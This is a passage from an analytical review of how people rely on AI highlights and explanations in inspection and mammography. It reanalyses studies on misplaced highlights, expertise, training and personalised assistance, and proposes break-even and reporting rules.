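The covariance on the left side shows whether the gain is related to overall skill. It is zero when people's scores vary equally with and without the aid, as they would if the aid had no effect. If weak performers really catch up, scores with the aid become more alike and the covariance is negative.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) took this approach in *CAD in mammography*, an earlier study of the same trial, averaging both ability and difficulty over the two conditions. They also used much more detailed data. Readers had marked every suspicious feature on a paper diagram, and the researchers entered 2,889 of these reports into a database. This let them see whether a reader had found the cancer or had recalled the patient because of something harmless.

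When the software highlighted a cancer, readers were more likely to detect it and call the patient back, especially when the reader was less accurate and the cancer was subtle. This supports the claim that highlights help weaker readers, and luck is much less likely to explain the result. It does not confirm that highlights harm stronger readers, because the analysis by ability covered only highlighted cancers. Readers as a group were less likely to detect cancers that were not highlighted, and more likely to mistake a harmless feature for cancer when it was highlighted.

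The reports also showed that about 13.5 per cent of the recalls in the less obvious cancer cases were for the wrong feature. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without. A study that counts only verdicts would score all of them as correct. The same can happen in a factory when an inspector rejects a defective board because of a harmless speck of dust, so a test of skill should require people to mark the fault as well as report it.

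### Experience and specialist training

Researchers often expect experience to protect people from an AI's errors. Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues tested mammogram readers with different levels of experience and expected wrong AI predictions to influence less experienced radiologists most, according to Inside Precision Medicine. *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to wrong explanations. An expert bird-watcher can use knowledge of habitats, migration and the differences between males and females to judge both the AI's answer and its explanation. A beginner without this knowledge may be unable to tell that an explanation is wrong.

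The argument is most plausible when the explanation contains a claim that an expert can check. A misplaced highlight on a circuit board only marks a place to look. Beginners and experts may both see at once that the marked chip is sound. The important decision is then whether to search the rest of the board, and knowing a lot about chips does not settle it.

Bad highlights can mislead even experienced professionals. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested working screening staff on 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the software's highlights, and 19 others later read the same cases without them. The table shows how many of the cancers each group recalled.

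| | With prompts | Without prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
| Prompts only elsewhere (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| No prompts at all (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% | −16 points |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without them, overall sensitivity was still lower with prompts (61 against 73 per cent).

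The groups were not randomly assigned, because the researchers planned the comparison only after the first group had done surprisingly badly. The top row shows cancers that were correctly prompted. Correct prompts should help, or at least do no harm, yet the group with prompts recalled fewer of these cancers too. The difference was not statistically significant, but this group may have been more reluctant to recall patients in general, as it also recalled slightly fewer healthy patients. If that reluctance lowered the share of cancers recalled by 9 points throughout, only about 4 points of the loss would be specific to misplaced prompts, compared with 16 for missing ones. The study is therefore better evidence that an image without highlights falsely reassures professionals than that a misplaced highlight misleads them.

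Professional grade did not protect the first group. Twelve of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 who read without prompts, although Alberdi and colleagues considered the groups equivalent in experience and qualifications. Everyone in the first group had already used the software in the main trial, where it marked a much larger share of the cancers. They may have learned there that a film without prompts was usually normal, and then assumed the same in cases where this was no longer true. Experience with an AI can increase reliance on it, and a study that records only years in the profession would miss this.

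The prompts may have misled these readers either by leading them to stop searching early or by leading them to dismiss a cancer they had seen because the computer had not marked it. Readers were told to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the prompts, which makes dismissal more likely than it would be with a highlight that appears from the start. Greater skill at spotting faint signs would not help a reader who then dismisses them.

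Other research suggests that experience changes which mistakes people make. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 radiology study by Jussupow and colleagues. Experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis, while novices were more easily misled by wrong advice. If this also applies to highlights, experienced inspectors would benefit less from correct highlights and be misled less by wrong ones. A study that tested people only with wrong advice would find an advantage for experienced radiologists but would not measure how often they ignore correct advice.

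Non-specialists with some training may be well placed to use highlights, because they can judge a marked area that they might have missed alone. *Fool Me Once?* cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which visual explanations improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not specialists in the task. That study's title limits the benefit to correct advice, so the result fits the finding that correct prompts help less accurate mammogram readers, but it does not establish how such physicians respond to misplaced highlights.

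The participants in *Fool Me Once?* were mainly doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the 80 images. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When a correct verdict came with a poorly rated saliency map, or a wrong verdict with a highly rated one, participants were about 5 percentage points less accurate than without an explanation. Training in the task did not remove the effect of a mismatched map, though the figure combines two quite different kinds of mismatch.

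The 85 participants differed little in overall accuracy. In the study's statistical model, the variance in log-odds was 0.059 between people and 0.295 between images. For an image that an average participant judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, people one standard deviation below and above average would be right about 65 and 75 per cent of the time. The average participant would be right about 58 per cent of the time on an image one standard deviation harder, and about 80 per cent on one that much easier. So a study that recruits only people with similar training has little chance of finding an effect of expertise. The model included variation between people in accuracy but not in the effect of saliency maps, so these figures do not show whether the maps affected everyone equally.

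Comparing professions doesn't show how experience affects reliance on explanations. In the experiments by Senoner and colleagues, heatmaps led factory workers to overrule more of the AI's wrong predictions and radiologists to overrule fewer. But the two groups inspected different images with different AIs, and either difference could explain the result. To isolate the effect of experience, researchers need to give beginners and veterans in the same job the same images and highlights.

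### Confidence in one's own expertise

People's estimates of their skill may predict their use of advice better than their actual skill does, because they have to decide whether to follow the advice before they know who is right. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They analysed data from 455 people recruited online, who had rated their own financial skills beforehand. In each of eight tasks, participants chose an option, usually saw written advice from an AI, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether their choices were right.

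The researchers measured acceptance in the last two tasks, where the AI always recommended an option the participant had not chosen. They classed the 115 people with the highest self-ratings, about a quarter of the sample, as experts.

The experiment had two versions, and both included self-rated experts. In the version that gave advice on every task, the experts switched to the AI's option 38.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.4 per cent for the other participants.

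Refusing the AI's recommendation was often harmless, because each task had two good options and the AI recommended the second if a participant had already chosen the first. But better first choices do not fully explain why self-rated experts switched less often. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first choice, initial confidence and other factors, the experts' odds of switching were still about a third of the other participants' odds.

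In the other version, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle tasks. Self-rated experts then accepted 53.3 per cent of its later recommendations, and the others accepted 68.1 per cent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' greater openness than in the constant-advice version to a lighter mental burden, since they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgement. Participants were also told in the instructions for this version that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, which may have made its advice more credible. In the constant-advice version, the AI recommended an alternative good option on those two tasks, so participants may have grown tired of being contradicted.

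The study had no images or highlights, and it measured whether people accepted an answer, not how thoroughly they examined the evidence. In inspection, confidence could either help or hurt. A confident inspector who finds nothing at a highlight may search the rest of the board, trusting that they would spot any fault. Another may decide that the AI is wrong and pass the board. If the highlight is misplaced and the fault is elsewhere, the first inspector may find it, but the second will miss it. Self-rated expertise might therefore predict very well who disagrees with the AI, yet fail to predict who misses faults because of a misplaced highlight.

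Studies of attitudes also leave unclear whether expertise increases or decreases reliance on explanations. Spitzer and colleagues cite manufacturing research in which practitioners with more expertise were more accepting of explanations, and a chess experiment in which expertise reduced trust. The tasks and measures differed, and neither acceptance nor trust shows how far someone searched.

### Knowledge of AI

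An inspector who knows how saliency maps fail has a reason to keep searching after an empty highlight, but hardly any evidence shows whether people act on that knowledge during an inspection. None of the few expertise studies in Müller's 2024 review tested this.

General knowledge of an AI's weaknesses may also be too vague to help with a particular set of images. Before the British mammography trial, the readers learned how often prompts typically appear and saw examples of cases where the software tends to misplace them. Twenty of these readers later took part in the 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues, where the software missed two thirds of the cancers instead of about 30 per cent. Only ten completed the questionnaire afterwards. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the main trial because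 there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

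## How to allow for the differences in a team of people and AI

An employer who introduces highlights has to decide who sees them, when, and after what training. If highlights help most inspectors but harm some, the employer can improve the highlights and training for everyone, or give different inspectors different displays.

### A break-even rule

Consider only the faulty products that the AI has correctly called faulty, and let q be the share of these with a misplaced highlight. If b is the highlight benefit and h the highlight harm, highlights reduce the number of missed faults as long as

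q < b / (b + h)

The rule holds because correct highlights prevent (1 − q) × b errors per product and misplaced ones cause q × h. The rule and the figures derived from it below are new calculations. In the second chocolate experiment, Müller and colleagues found an average benefit of 30.8 points and an average harm of 24.8. These averages give the 55 per cent limit mentioned earlier, well above the 18 per cent of highlights that were misplaced. For a hypothetical inspector with a benefit of 10 points and a harm of 60, the limit is 14 per cent, and the same highlights would lead to about three more missed faults per 100.

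Someone has to measure q by comparing the highlight with the actual fault on a sample of products, because q can't be worked out from the accuracy of the AI's verdicts. The rule also leaves out the time saved and the intact products that are wrongly rejected. The values of b and h can change with q, because people search more when they learn that highlights are often wrong.

Raw individual scores are too imprecise for this rule, as one person's measured harm in the chocolate experiment has a standard error of about 16 points. Suppose the inspector's benefit of 10 points and harm of 60 were measured in that experiment. Shrinking them towards the group averages, using the reliabilities estimated earlier (about 0.8 for benefit and 0.66 for harm), gives a benefit of 14 and a harm of 48, which raises the limit to 23 per cent. If 18 per cent of highlights were misplaced, an employer would take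 this inspector's highlights away based on the raw scores but keep them based on the adjusted ones.

### One display for everyone

The simplest policy is to give everyone the same display. If only 2 per cent of highlights are misplaced, a misplaced highlight would have to harm an inspector more than 49 times as much as a correct one helps before highlights increased the number of faults they missed. Measuring individuals would then be a waste of effort. Evidence from real workers also supports this policy, since the heatmaps that improved inspection at Siemens were the same for everyone who saw them.

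The employer can still fit the display to the task. *Experimental Investigation of Explanation Presentation for Visual Tasks with XAI* (Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) tested people on a classic visual search task and a practical identification task. People performed better on a simple task when they saw only the AI's result, but adding a heatmap helped on a complex task if the heatmap was easy to interpret. A factory could therefore leave out highlights where faults are obvious and show them where faults are hard to find, without knowing anything about individual inspectors. The published abstract does not include how much participants differed, so some may have done better with the other display.

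### Training with misplaced highlights

Some inspectors always stop searching when they find no fault in the highlighted area. Training can show them the faults they have been missing elsewhere. It would have to include misplaced highlights and reveal where the fault was after each decision.

The evidence for such training is indirect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the studies in a meta-analysis, which had found that people with AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. Studies that told participants whether their decisions were right had somewhat better results. Explanations were associated with positive synergy, where the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, when participants also got this feedback, and with negative synergy when they did not. However, the studies also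 differed in other ways, such as their tasks, so feedback may not have caused the difference. The reanalysis also did not examine misplaced highlights separately from other explanations.

The content of the feedback probably matters. An inspector who passes a board after finding nothing at the highlight, and then learns only that the board was faulty, might decide to accept the AI's verdict whenever they find nothing at a highlight. They would then miss fewer defects when the highlight is misplaced, but they would also reject good boards when the AI raises a false alarm. Showing them the actual defect, such as a missing capacitor at the other end of the board, teaches the more useful lesson that the verdict can be right even when the highlight is wrong.

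The share of training images with misplaced highlights also matters. Misplaced highlights may be so rare at work that a realistic set would contain only one or two. A set with many more gives better practice but exaggerates how often they occur. In the experiment by Moher and colleagues, people adapted to the reliability of the marks within about 30 trials, so extra caution learned in training might soon fade. A trainer could use many misplaced highlights at first, then move to a realistic mix and tell inspectors how often highlights are misplaced at work.

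Training of this kind should mainly help inspectors who assume every empty highlight is a false alarm. An employer could test the training by randomly assigning half the inspectors to train with misplaced highlights and the other half on the same boards with correct ones, then comparing the two groups on new boards some weeks later.

### A judgement before the highlight

An employer can also require inspectors to search the product and give an answer before the highlight appears. The highlight then cannot shorten the search, but it cannot save time either. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare strategies, searching all 150 chocolate moulds before consulting the AI would lead to 12 errors. Checking the highlight first and searching only when it shows no fault would lead to the same number of errors with 80 searches. For inspectors who already do this, the requirement would almost double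 the number of searches without improving accuracy.

The extra work of searching before seeing the AI's highlights could prevent many misses by inspectors who would otherwise stop at the highlight. But people may search carelessly if they know they can revise their answer later, and they can still abandon a correct first answer. The mammogram readers who did worse with computer prompts had been told to examine the films before looking at the prompts.

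As a compromise, inspectors could be asked for a judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion on only some products, chosen at random. This would keep them in practice and provide useful data with less work than asking about every product. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) looks at whether people change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion, and also compares their confidence before and after. If an inspector answers "faulty" both times but becomes much less sure after seeing a misplaced highlight, the highlight has still influenced them.

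### Explanations fitted to traits

Traits have so far been weak predictors of who relies on AI, but they could still help in choosing how to present an explanation. The most developed research on this uses a tutoring system at the University of British Columbia. It teaches students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values for several variables that meet a set of conditions. When a student works in a way that usually leads to poor learning, the system gives a hint. The student can click a button to open up to six pages that explain why they received the hint and how the system chose it.

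In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019) tested 72 students. Of the 47 who received at least one hint, 30 could open explanations and 17 could not. The researchers measured 11 characteristics of the students, including need for cognition, conscientiousness, reading proficiency and visual working memory, and tracked their eyes.

Of the 30 students with access to explanations, 24 opened them at least once. These students spent an average of 38.5 seconds per hint on explanations, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to 140 seconds. Students with a higher need for cognition looked longer, and this trait accounted for 28 per cent of the variance in viewing time. Students who used explanations trusted the hints more and found them more helpful, but they did not learn significantly more. They achieved 49 per cent of their possible improvement between tests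 before and after the session, compared with 45 per cent for students without explanations.

This small average difference may hide opposite effects. Students low in conscientiousness seemed to learn more with explanations, and those high in it seemed to learn less (p = 0.035). But the researchers tested each of the 11 characteristics separately without correcting for multiple tests. If none of the characteristics mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 43 per cent. The comparison also left out the six students who never opened an explanation. The control group probably contained similar students, but the researchers could not identify them, so the groups were no longer fully comparable.

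Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, built on these results. They recruited only students who scored below the earlier study's median on both need for cognition and conscientiousness, reasoning that such students would benefit from explanations but tend to ignore them. For one group, the first explanation page opened automatically with each hint, and students who closed it within 27 seconds saw a box prompting them to reconsider. The other group had to open explanations themselves, as before.

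| | Explanation opened automatically | Explanation on request |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received hints | 20 | 16 |
| Went beyond the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Average share of possible improvement achieved | 70% | 20% |

The automatic page probably caused most of the extra attention. The box appeared for ten students, and seven of them dismissed it.

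The difference in learning is surprisingly large for such a small change to the display. The standard deviations were only 20 and 10 percentage points, so the two groups hardly overlapped. By comparison, the effect size in the 2019 study implies a standard deviation of about 33 points. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on an effect of this size.

Even if the effect is real, it does not show that fitting explanations to traits is useful, because no students with high scores took part, and they might have benefited just as much from the automatic page. Of the nine students who never opened an explanation on request, three had not noticed the button, which could happen to a student with any score. A proper test would give both displays to students with high and low scores and check whether the two groups do best with different displays. If they do not, the tutoring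 system should open the page for everyone.

It would also be a mistake to apply this method directly to highlights. The tutoring system had to draw students' attention to explanations, whereas some inspectors already pay too much attention to highlights. The closest equivalent would be a display that draws attention to the areas an inspector has not yet searched. Bahel and colleagues mention only two earlier works that designed and tested personalised explanations of AI behaviour, one on music recommendations and one on a tutoring system for probability.

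### Assistance fitted to behaviour

A system can observe how people respond to wrong advice and adapt accordingly, instead of using a questionnaire. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people's over-reliance rates were stable within a session, although personality questionnaires hardly predicted them. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues then tried to use these rates to choose a display.

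Participants recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens, and each alien posed a logic puzzle. A simulated AI recommended a medicine and gave an explanation. It recommended the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, a second-best one in 20 per cent and a wrong one in 20 per cent. Participants saw the recommendation before answering, after giving a first answer, or not at all. The over-reliance rate was the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that a participant followed.

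The first study, with 147 people, tested "probe questions", puzzles on which the researchers deliberately had the AI give a wrong recommendation. They split participants at the median into over-reliers and others, and two probes were enough to put 92 per cent of people in the right group. The introduction describes this as predicting behaviour on later trials, but according to the methods section, the groups were based on the first half of the session, which included the probes. At the pace participants worked, that half contained only about six second-best or wrong recommendations, and two of these were the probes. The 92 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well two probes predict what someone will do next, and even weaker evidence of how well they predict what that person will do a month later.

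In the second study, 526 people spent about six minutes answering two probes and then saw one of four displays. The display designed for over-reliers hid the AI's recommendation when the AI was uncertain and otherwise showed it before they answered. The display designed for everyone else always showed a recommendation, usually before they answered. In the table, accuracy is the participant's average score minus the AI's, where choosing the best medicine earns one point and choosing the second-best earns half a point.

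| Display after the probes | Accuracy, over-reliers | Accuracy, others | Seconds per puzzle, over-reliers | Seconds per puzzle, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for the person's own group | +0.03 | +0.05 | 32.5 | 50.6 |
| Designed for the other group | −0.03 | +0.08 | 37.5 | 39.8 |
| Recommendation always shown first | −0.03 | +0.09 | 31.0 | 43.5 |
| Random mix | −0.10 | +0.09 | 39.1 | 48.6 |

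Over-reliers were significantly more accurate with the display designed for them than with any other. Across all participants, though, personalisation did not significantly improve accuracy, and those who were not over-reliers took longer with the display designed for them than with two of the alternatives.

The table also suggests a simpler policy of hiding uncertain recommendations from everyone, as the display designed for over-reliers does. The others who saw that display scored +0.08 and took only 39.8 seconds per puzzle. If everyone had seen it, average accuracy would have been about +0.06, compared with +0.04 for personalisation. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that sorting people into groups worked better.

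This policy worked under ideal conditions, because the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong. A real classifier can be confident when it is wrong, and its confidence in a verdict does not show whether the highlight is in the right place. But even an imperfect filter for doubtful highlights could be useful. Suppose 18 of 100 highlights on faulty boards are misplaced, and a filter removes 12 of these along with 10 correct ones. Inspectors would then see only the verdict on those boards. The table shows how many missed faults the highlights would then prevent per 100 boards.

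| | All highlights shown | Doubtful highlights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average participant in the second chocolate experiment | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Invented inspector (benefit 10, harm 60) | −2.6 | 3.6 |

The filter makes almost no difference to the average participant, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that it was useless. But highlights now help the vulnerable inspector instead of hurting them, and nobody has to find out who this inspector is.

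### Strategies that change with the display

A display can also change the habits it is meant to suit. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues measured how often people outside the over-relier group followed completely wrong recommendations. In the first study, everyone saw randomly mixed displays for ten minutes before personalisation began. The rate was about 22 per cent whatever they saw afterwards, and these people seemed to have learned to check the AI's answer. In the second study, personalisation began after about six minutes. The rate was 41 per cent with the personalised display and 18 per cent for those who kept the random mix. Some people in this study copied the AI and others ignored it.

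The researchers conclude that early experience shapes how people use an AI. If so, inspectors should see a good mix of correct and misplaced highlights in their first hours, before any system adapts to them. But sorting errors may also have contributed, because the researchers classified people in the second study from only two probes and probably put some over-reliers in the wrong group. The personalised display then showed these people every wrong recommendation before they had worked out their own answer, while the random mix showed some of those recommendations afterwards.

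### Learned policies

Other systems learn by trial and error what to show and when. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Modiste, a tool that uses contextual bandits, which are programs that try different options and increasingly choose the one that has worked best in similar cases. Modiste learns a separate policy for each person, choosing between forms of support such as an expert consensus or a language model's prediction. The paper uses simulations to identify the kinds of expertise for which a personal policy should outperform a shared one. Personalisation makes most sense if people are good at different things, for example if one inspector needs help with cracks and another with missing parts.

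AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, a press release on research by Buçinca and Gajos, describes two experiments with policies from reinforcement learning, a broader family of trial-and-error methods. People were significantly more accurate with policies trained to maximise accuracy than with support that always gave them the answer. In many cases, people using these policies also did better than either people or the AI alone. But always giving the answer is a weak baseline, and the alien puzzles suggest that a fixed rule that hides uncertain advice would be harder to beat.

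Inspection also makes this kind of learning difficult. The program needs data on whether each decision was right, but a factory may discover a missed fault months later or never. If the program counts every passed board without a complaint as a success, it may learn to favour displays that make people miss faults. Misplaced highlights are rare, so a separate policy for each inspector would have few relevant cases to learn from.

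### Who should work with the AI

An employer can also decide which people work with the AI at all. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimated people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with an AI. Their data came from 667 people who worked on reasoning tasks with and without a chatbot. They used item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In simplified form, the model is

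log-odds of a correct answer alone = θᵢ − dⱼ

log-odds of a correct answer with AI = κᵢ − dⱼ

Here θᵢ is person i's solo ability, κᵢ is their joint ability with AI and dⱼ is the difficulty of question j. If AI helped everyone equally, κᵢ would equal θᵢ plus a constant, and we could rank people for work with AI by testing them without it.

The two abilities turned out to be distinct. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which discusses the study, cites as evidence a difference in predictive accuracy of 50.9, about five times its standard error. People who gained more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to gain more on those it could not (a correlation of 0.80). This would be surprising if they had only copied its answers.

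On average, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 23 with Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model. People with low solo ability gained the most, though those with high solo ability still had the best results. According to Riedl and Weidmann, theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, predicted how well people did with the AI but not how well they did alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) found that perspective-taking, curiosity and humility about one's own knowledge mattered more than raw cognitive ability, though this short paper describes its results as preliminary.

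These skills may matter less with highlights, because highlights don't let an inspector ask the AI what it has overlooked. The method is more useful here than the finding about theory of mind. Suppose a factory has one line with AI and one without. One inspector misses 10 per cent of faults alone and 8 per cent with AI, and another misses 15 per cent alone and 5 per cent with AI. Giving the AI to the first inspector, who is better alone, leads to an average miss rate of 11.5 per cent. Giving it to the second reduces the average to 7.5 per cent. Researchers would have to estimate joint ability separately for correct and misplaced highlights, because the same person may do very well with correct ones and badly with misplaced ones.

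### What a report on a team should state

Separate tests of the person and the AI cannot replace a test of the two together. *ChatBench* collected answers to 396 questions from users alone, from two language models alone and from users working with the models. It found that the models' accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of the users who worked with them. A team also needs to know in which cases the person and the AI are each likely to be right. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) cites a mathematical result that a rule for combining their answers generally cannot outperform both of them if it uses only their overall accuracy.

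Besides the average, a report on inspectors and highlights should therefore state:

- error rates for each of the five outcomes, with and without highlights, so that readers can recalculate the effect for their own mix of products
- the error rates of people alone and of the AI alone
- the real standard deviation of the highlight effect between people, with its uncertainty and the number of trials per person
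- the estimated share of people who make more errors with highlights, at a stated share of misplaced ones
- the time people take and how it varies.

The second chocolate experiment shows why a team must be compared with both the AI alone and people alone. With highlights, participants made errors in 12.5 per cent of trials, fewer than the 20 per cent they would have made by always accepting the AI's verdict. But the experiment had no trials without AI, so it cannot show whether the team also made fewer errors than people working alone.

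Estimating the share of people harmed by highlights requires a statistical model, because counting the people who scored worse with them can greatly overstate the harm. Suppose that highlights reduce errors by 10 points on average, that the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each person's measured effect has a standard error of 10 points. About 19 per cent of people would seem to do worse with highlights, but the true share would be about 2 per cent.

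If people answer before they see the AI's output, the report should also state how often they switch to wrong AI answers and how often they reject right ones, as *Adjust for Trust* (2025) does. The report should give these figures separately for correct and misplaced highlights.

Regulators can also use such figures. Many policy frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act, call for human oversight on the assumption that adding a person will reduce errors, as Buçinca points out in a quote published by Harvard's engineering school. Reporting results by outcome would show which of the AI's errors that person catches.

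### The case against personalisation

Individual scores from short experiments are too noisy to justify personal displays, but routine work can provide many more trials. To measure how much misplaced highlights harm one inspector, with a standard error of about 5 points, an employer would need about 150 faulty images with misplaced highlights and 150 with only a correct verdict. If one in 50 images were planted for this purpose, the inspector would have to check 15,000 images, which would take about 44 hours at the pace set in the Siemens experiment.

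Even after a week of measurement, people keep changing as they gain experience, get used to a new version of the AI or adapt to the display itself. The alien puzzles took 20 minutes and the tutoring sessions less than three hours, so neither shows whether a display that suits someone today will suit them next month. A system could keep measuring, but its older results would become less relevant before it had enough new ones, and the display might change so often that inspectors never learn how to use it.

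Continuous measurement also burdens workers, who would have to accept planted faults, perhaps eye tracking, and a personal score that a manager could use for other purposes. Airport baggage screeners already see planted images. But inspectors who know they are being tested may search more carefully whenever an image looks planted, which makes the score misleading. Swaroop and colleagues point out that their participants could not tell which puzzles were probes, whereas a doctor would notice a fake patient. A personal display can also slow people down, as it did for those outside the over-relier group, and this would be unfair if their pay depended on speed.

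Letting inspectors switch highlights on and off would avoid the monitoring, but they would be choosing without knowing which faults they had missed. It might be better to plant images only during training and show the results only to the inspector. Someone who misses most faults when the highlights are misplaced could then practise more or choose to search before looking at the highlight. The employer would need only the group's results to estimate the average harm, compare training methods and decide how strictly to filter doubtful highlights.
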